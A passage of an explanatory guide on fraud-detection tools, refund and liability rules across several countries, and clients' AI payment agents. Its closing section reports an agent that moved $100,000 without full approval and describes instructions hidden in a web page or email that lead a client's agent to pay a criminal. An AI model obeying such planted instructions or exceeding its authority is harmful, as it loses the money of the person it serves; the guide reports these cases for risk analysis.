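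These checks have limits. A fraudulent firm can be on the register, as Madoff's was. A thief may have taken over the builder's telephone number as well as his mailbox. And if a client has only ever dealt with the suspected fraudster, she has no earlier number to ring. If the seller of an investment isn't on the register either, the adviser should recommend that she not sign, however good the contract looks.

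### Who may do what

| Act | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine an email | The tool | The recipient can see what it stopped, and staff can release it the same day |
| Warn a client about a message | The tool; a person if the evidence is unclear | The warning gives a specific reason |
| Tell a client that a sender or seller is genuine | A person | Only after a register check or a call to a known number |
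| Advise against signing | The adviser, or a colleague if the adviser would lose fees | After reading the clauses that the tool quoted and checking the seller |
| Refuse to pay an invoice | An employee with authority over the payment; the tool may only hold it | Until someone other than the person who entered the payment has confirmed the bank details |

The last row applies when the firm pays bills for a client. If the client pays the invoice herself, the adviser can warn her and alert her bank, which follows its own rules on holds and refusals. She also decides whether to sign a contract. If the evidence points to fraud, the earlier advice on clients who insist applies.

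Unlike a warning, refusing to pay may lead a genuine builder to stop work or charge interest, so the firm should call him on the day the invoice arrives. If nobody can reach him, the firm can pay into the account it used last time, provided he confirmed that account before the suspicious email.

An adviser can point to a clause and explain why it worries him, but he isn't the client's lawyer, and in some American states interpreting a contract for her could count as practising law without a licence. She needs legal advice before she signs if the contract puts her home at risk, makes her guarantee somebody else's debt, commits her to future payments she can't limit, or sends disputes to a foreign court. She also needs it if neither the tool nor the adviser can explain an important clause in plain words. The register check should come first, because it takes ten minutes and may show that the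 company doesn't exist, which would save her the lawyer's fee.

If the client has already signed a contract, she should see a lawyer before she stops paying, since a real seller could sue her. If she has already paid and suspects fraud, she should ring her bank first and a lawyer later that day, because the money may still be in the recipient's account for an hour or two.

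## Who bears the loss when the decision was wrong

If the money is gone by the time the client rings her bank, she, the bank or some other firm has to bear the loss. Many countries have rules for sharing fraud losses, but few have rules covering the harm a bank does by stopping a genuine payment.

### Missed frauds and wrongful stops

A missed fraud costs the client a known sum, which she can prove with her bank statement. After a wrongful hold, freeze or closure, she usually still has her money, but she has to prove any other harm, such as a late fee, and show that the bank caused it.

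Compensation for this second kind of loss tends to be small and late. In December 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay $160 million to more than a million people. The bank had improperly frozen or closed their accounts between 2011 and 2016, relying largely on an automated fraud detection system, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2026). The payments averaged less than $160 each and were ordered at least six years after the accounts were frozen or closed.

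The National Consumer Law Center points out that no US law requires a bank to freeze or close an account because it suspects fraud. A lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons, but a bank that closes an account has to notify the customer only if it used a report from a consumer reporting agency, and even then it doesn't have to give its reasons. The organisation wants Congress to require reasons and a right to dispute the decision in both cases.

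Refund rules that cover only missed frauds push banks towards stopping more payments. Take the earlier example of a £2,000 fraud and a £30 wrongful stop, with its break-even chance of 1.5%. Suppose the bank itself bears only £5 of the £30, and the client bears the rest:

- With no duty to refund, a missed fraud might cost the bank £20 in staff time. It would save money by stopping the payment only if the chance of fraud exceeded 20%.
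- Under the British refund rule, the bank would bear about £950 of the fraud. It would save money by stopping any payment with a chance of fraud above 0.5%.

The refund duty gives the bank a strong reason to catch frauds, but at a threshold of 0.5% it would stop about 199 genuine payments for every fraud. The bank would have an incentive to set the right threshold if it bore the same share of the loss from a stopped genuine payment as of the loss from a fraud. Here it bears 47.5% of the fraud loss, so it should also bear 47.5% of the £30 loss from stopping a genuine payment, or about £14.

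The recipient's bank has a similar reason to close accounts. If the warehouse worker's five payers all claimed refunds for scams, his bank would owe about £750 under the British rule, which could be more than it earns from his account in several years. It would probably owe him much less for closing the account by mistake.

### Five sets of rules

| Rules | Losses covered | Who pays | Main limits | Wrongful stops |
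|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: mandatory refund, since October 2024 | Authorised scams by bank transfer within the UK | The client's bank, up to £85,000 a claim; the recipient's bank repays half | Excess of up to £100; no refund for gross negligence or the client's own fraud | Interest and charges caused by the power to delay payments; otherwise a complaint |
| United States: Regulation E | Unauthorised electronic transfers from consumer accounts | The client's bank, above the client's share of $50 or $500 | No refund for authorised scams or most wire transfers; unlimited client share for some late reports | Damages if the bank breaks the account terms by not paying |
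| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | Scam losses linked to a firm's breach of its duties | The bank, telecoms company or online platform at fault | No automatic refund | Protection for firms that act proportionately and in good faith, for up to 28 days |
| Singapore: Shared Responsibility Framework, since December 2024 | Phishing in which a thief uses stolen login details to pay | The bank if it broke a duty, then the telecoms company, otherwise the client | No refund for authorised scams | No set compensation |
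| EU: agreed Payment Services Regulation | Unauthorised payments, impersonation of the client's own provider, and some failures to prevent fraud | Usually the client's bank, which may recover money from others | No general refund for investment, romance or fake police scams | A way to have errors corrected, but no set compensation |

Britain has the broadest refund right for authorised scams. In the first nine months of that right, payment firms returned 88% of the money lost in the claims it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule. Even if Mrs Philipp had sent her £700,000 within the UK, the cap on refunds would have limited her automatic refund to about 12% of it, although the ombudsman can award more when a bank is at fault. The regulator promised an independent review after 12 months, according to Mondaq's *Payment Services And Payment Systems In 2026*.

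A British bank that alleges gross negligence has to prove it. The bank needs to show that it told the client why this payment looked like a scam, and a general warning that she clicked past is not enough. If the client's vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself, the standard of caution doesn't apply and the bank can't deduct the excess from her refund.

Australia and Singapore tie compensation to whether firms met their duties. An Australian victim has to show that a bank, telecoms company or platform failed in a duty, such as taking reasonable steps to detect scams. These duties apply only once the government has designated the firm's sector. In Singapore, a bank's duties include watching for accounts that are being emptied quickly. If an account with at least S$50,000 loses more than half its balance within 24 hours, the bank must block the payments until the client confirms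 them, or hold them for at least a day. A bank that fails to do this may have to cover the loss.

Making firms pay only for breaches gives them a clear reason to meet their duties, but the client bears the loss when everyone did their job and the fraud succeeded anyway. A British client gets her money back in that case, but even a bank with excellent controls has to pay, and it may respond by delaying more payments.

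### What the EU regulation will refund

The Council of the EU formally adopted its position on the Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, according to The Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. Its economic affairs committee backed the text by 45 votes to two, and only a majority of all MEPs could still reject or amend it, according to The Paypers (2026).

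The regulation enters into force 20 days after publication, and most of it applies 21 months later. If the EU publishes it between mid-January and the end of March 2027, The Paypers expects the main refund rules to apply between November 2028 and January 2029. Two provisions, on checking the payee's name and on liability for mistakes in that check, apply six months later.

The new refund right covers consumers deceived by someone who poses as their own payment provider and uses what appears to be the provider's phone number, email address, website, app or other channel. It doesn't cover investment scams, romance scams or scams by criminals posing as the police. If the caller who wants the client to move £9,000 to a "safe" account claims to be from her bank and displays its number, the bank must refund her, but this right doesn't help her if he claims to be a police officer.

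The defrauded customer must tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to refund her in full or refuse with written reasons, according to Finologee, which sells software to banks. It can refuse if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence, and it has the burden of proof. Before concluding that she was grossly negligent, it must ask her what happened. Neither her silence nor the fact that she passed the identity check proves gross negligence. Ignoring a specific warning is one factor that counts against her, so the wording of the bank's warnings may determine who bears the loss.

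A victim of another kind of scam may still get a refund if her bank failed in its preventive duties. If the bank did not monitor transactions, it must refund a fraudulent payment. If the recipient's bank failed to monitor, it must compensate the victim's bank. The recipient's bank is also liable if it released the money despite having clear and incontrovertible evidence of fraud. René Repasi, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the regulation, said banks must "share more of the burden if they fail to do their part", as quoted in TechSpot's *EU strikes deal on new payment rules*.

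It's less clear what happens when a working tool gives a fraud a low score. As Finologee describes the rule, a bank has to refund a fraud if it didn't apply monitoring, not whenever monitoring fails to catch one. A bank would probably have to refund an investment scam if its tool had been switched off for the weekend, but probably not just because the tool scored the scam at 12 out of 100. The EBA's technical standards will have to settle how much monitoring is enough when a bank runs a tool but has set it so loosely that it rarely flags anything.

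In *The strategic impact of PSD3 and PSR* (Ifrim, 2026), Scott McInnes of the law firm Bird & Bird says that liability will be tied more closely to duties to prevent fraud, including for companies outside the payments industry. A hosting service that ignores notices about fraudulent content can lose its legal protection and have to compensate the banks. Telecoms companies must act against faked caller numbers, but the regulation gives banks no right to recover refunds from them.

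### A £10,000 scam in Britain and the United States

Suppose a caller claims to be from a client's bank and says her savings are in danger. The amounts below are for a loss of £10,000 in Britain and $10,000 in the United States, assuming she isn't classed as vulnerable and nobody recovers the money.

| What happens | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| She sends the money herself | She gets back at least £9,900 | She has no general right to a refund |
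| She reads out a passcode, and the caller sends the money by an ordinary electronic transfer | She gets back at least £9,965, unless the bank proves gross negligence | She gets back at least $9,950 if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft, or $9,500 if she takes a few weeks |
| She reads out a passcode, and the caller sends a wire transfer | The same as for any unauthorised payment | She may get nothing if the bank followed an agreed security procedure |

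In the first British case, the bank normally has five business days to refund the customer, though it can pause that deadline to ask for information. If it deducts the full £100 excess, it recovers £4,950 from the recipient's bank and bears £4,950 itself. A ten-minute call costs £5 of an analyst's time, so calling saves this bank money if more than one call in 990 prevents such a scam. In the American case, a call would save the client $10,000, but the law would not have required her bank to refund that loss. Rust (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America, calls US protection for scam victims "at best thin". Zelle, a US payment network, has required its banks to refund victims of some impersonation scams since 2023, but this is a private rule, not a law.

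When a caller tricks a client in America, who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the client or the thief made the transfer. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a client tricked into revealing her login has not "furnished" it to the thief, so a transfer he makes with it is unauthorised. Her carelessness doesn't increase her share of the loss, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. But if she doesn't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it, she may bear the full loss from any later transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

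Wire transfers follow different rules because Regulation E excludes the main wire systems. The National Consumer Law Center's *Strategies to Prevent Payment Fraud* (2025) attributes this exclusion to the regulation's interpretation of the Act rather than to the Act's wording. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, explains that state commercial law applies instead. If the bank and client agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the client is generally bound even by an order she never authorised.

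### What a vendor contract can shift

A bank that buys its fraud tool owes its clients the same refunds as a bank that built its own. The client has a contract with the bank but usually not with the vendor. British outsourcing rules leave the firm fully responsible for important functions it outsources. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, similarly concludes from Bank of America's penalty that banks can't give up their compliance responsibilities to technology.

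Firms can, however, agree by contract which of them bears the loss once the client has been repaid. DLA Piper (2025) advises banks and their payment partners to specify who investigates disputes, who monitors for fraud and who pays for a missed legal deadline. According to Finologee, the agreed EU text adds a statutory claim against technical providers for failures of strong customer authentication within their control, up to the amount of the payment.

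The vendor's liability cap matters as much as its promise to pay. Suppose a faulty update makes a tool miss 300 frauds averaging £2,000, and the bank has to bear the full £600,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £200,000, the bank still loses £400,000.

The bank also has to prove that the vendor caused the loss. If a fraudulent payment scored 78 and the bank referred payments to a person only at 80 or above, the vendor can argue that the bank chose to let such payments through. The contract should set a minimum recall at an agreed false positive rate, tested on the bank's own past cases, instead of promising a level of accuracy. It should also require the vendor to give notice before changing the model and to provide the records behind each score.

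### When an adviser ignored a flag or gave a wrong all-clear

A client who loses money to a fraud can generally hold her adviser liable only if she shows that he failed to take the care his role required and that proper care would have prevented the loss. If Ruth's adviser had ignored the alert on her $180,000 withdrawal, she would have had a good argument that he was careless, but she would also have needed to show that a call or a hold would have stopped her. Mrs Philipp's case shows why that can be difficult, since she paid after a police officer had warned her in person.

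In 2025, a US court decided a case about ignored alerts, though it involved a credit union rather than an adviser. A criminal posing as a supplier sent new bank details to the manufacturer Studco, which paid more than $550,000 into an account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union. The credit union's software had flagged that the supplier's name didn't match the account, but nobody reviewed the alerts. A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay the money. The federal appeals court reversed the order because the credit union was liable under the law on these transfers only if it actually knew about the mismatch, and an unread alert didn't count as knowledge.

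A rule that holds a bank liable only for what it actually knew makes it safer for the bank to leave fraud alerts unread. An adviser shouldn't expect the same protection, because a duty of care covers what he should have noticed as well as what he knew. If an alert reached his inbox on Monday and he didn't open it until Friday, it is evidence against him.

Wrongly telling someone that a transaction is safe can create liability that saying nothing would not. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency asked a bank whether a company was creditworthy, relied on the favourable answer and lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords held that a person who gives careless information can be liable to someone who reasonably relies on it. The bank was not liable because it had answered "without responsibility". A British adviser can't count on a similar disclaimer today, since consumer law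 prevents a business from excluding its duty to serve a consumer with reasonable care.

A firm is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answer. The decision concerns a small claim and doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would fit a firm whose scam checker labels a fraudulent invoice as genuine.

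Suppose a tool finds no warning signs in the builder's invoice, the adviser tells his client that it is genuine, and she sends £9,000 to a thief. She has a strong claim against him if a competent adviser would have rung the builder first. Her claim is much weaker if he told her that nobody had confirmed the sender and that she should ring before paying. In Britain her bank would probably refund at least £8,900, leaving little to claim from the adviser. An American client would get no such refund, so she would have more reason to sue him.

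Decided cases about US brokers offer limited guidance because most disputes go to FINRA arbitration, where arbitrators need not explain an award unless both sides ask them to. The adviser's best protection is a record of what the tool flagged, what he checked and the words he used with the client.

### When the client's own AI agent pays

A client may also give her bank login to an AI agent and ask it to pay bills or move her savings. Because the agent uses her password, the bank may be unable to tell its actions from hers. The question of who bears the loss became urgent after Meta launched its Muse assistant in September 2026.

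Between 13 and 20 October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they block outside agents from logging in as clients, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Wells Fargo allows them at the client's risk. Since 24 November, its terms have treated everything an agent does as authorised by the client, and JPMorgan's terms will do the same from January 2027. Citi updated its terms in November to make clients responsible for agents they let in. According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citizens and PNC made similar changes, and Citi's terms leave the client at fault even if someone hacks the agent.

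Evidence of actual losses is limited. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that the October reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers. Jones Walker repeats one press account of an agent that reset a client's password and moved $100,000 without her full approval. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. If agents moved idle deposits to accounts that pay interest, matching a 3% rate would cost the three largest holders $47 billion a year, according to an estimate in The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026).

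The legal dispute depends on Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority". The definition excludes transfers by a person the client gave her login to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Goodwin concludes that a client who gives an agent her login is responsible even when the agent goes beyond her instructions. The regulation's official commentary makes a client liable when a relative she gave her card to overspends, which supports Goodwin's conclusion by analogy.

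Jones Walker objects that the regulation never contemplated a transfer made by anything but a person. That objection may not help the client. If software isn't a person, its transfer may not count as one by "a person other than the consumer", and she could fall outside the regulation's protection. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the bank will argue that she furnished her login to that company. But banks can't be sure of winning. In *New Reg E Liability*, a lawyer's commentary, Lande (2026) warns that these tools could dramatically increase what banks owe.

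The answer probably depends on what went wrong:

- The agent misunderstands her and pays the wrong person. The bank has the better argument, and she would have to claim against the agent's provider.
- A criminal hacks the provider, steals her login and uses it himself. The CFPB's guidance treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief hacks a third party that holds the client's login, so the bank should refund her.
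- A fake agent tricks her into giving up her login. She hasn't furnished it in the legal sense, so this transfer is also unauthorised.
- A criminal hides instructions in a web page or email, and her real agent follows them and pays him. This is the hardest case, because the criminal caused the transfer by fraud but never had her login.

New account terms can't remove the client's legal rights. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank may not use an agreement to impose more liability than the regulation permits. A term that makes the client pay after any hack would therefore probably be unenforceable if a thief stole her login from the provider. The terms are more likely to be enforceable if the agent made a mistake, but in that case they add little to the regulation.

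US officials haven't settled who bears the loss when an AI tool makes a wrong decision. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that a Treasury nominee declined to tell senators who should be responsible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told Congress in September that AI developers should be "liable for what they build and generate". Lawyers expect the question to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

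Making the provider pay has a practical advantage, because the provider can improve the agent and the client can't. But the provider would need protection against a client who regrets a purchase and claims she never asked for it. Goodwin advises providers to keep a record of what the client authorised, set limits on amounts and types of payee, and require her approval for unusual payments. Those records would also help an honest client whose agent ignored her limits.

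In Britain, the mandatory refund covers people whom a fraudster deceived into paying, so it may not apply if the fraudster deceived only the client's software.

For now, a client should let an agent read her balances and prepare payments but approve each payment herself. If she wants it to pay for shopping, a credit card is safer than a bank login in the United States, because she can dispute charges for goods that don't arrive as agreed. For other payments, she can use a separate account with no overdraft and a small balance, such as $300, to limit what a mistaken or hijacked agent can lose. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood, a US broker, offers agent accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a switch that stops the agent, though the client still bears the risk. If the agent loses money, she should change her password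 and tell her bank at once that the agent no longer has permission, because under Regulation E that notice protects her against later transfers.
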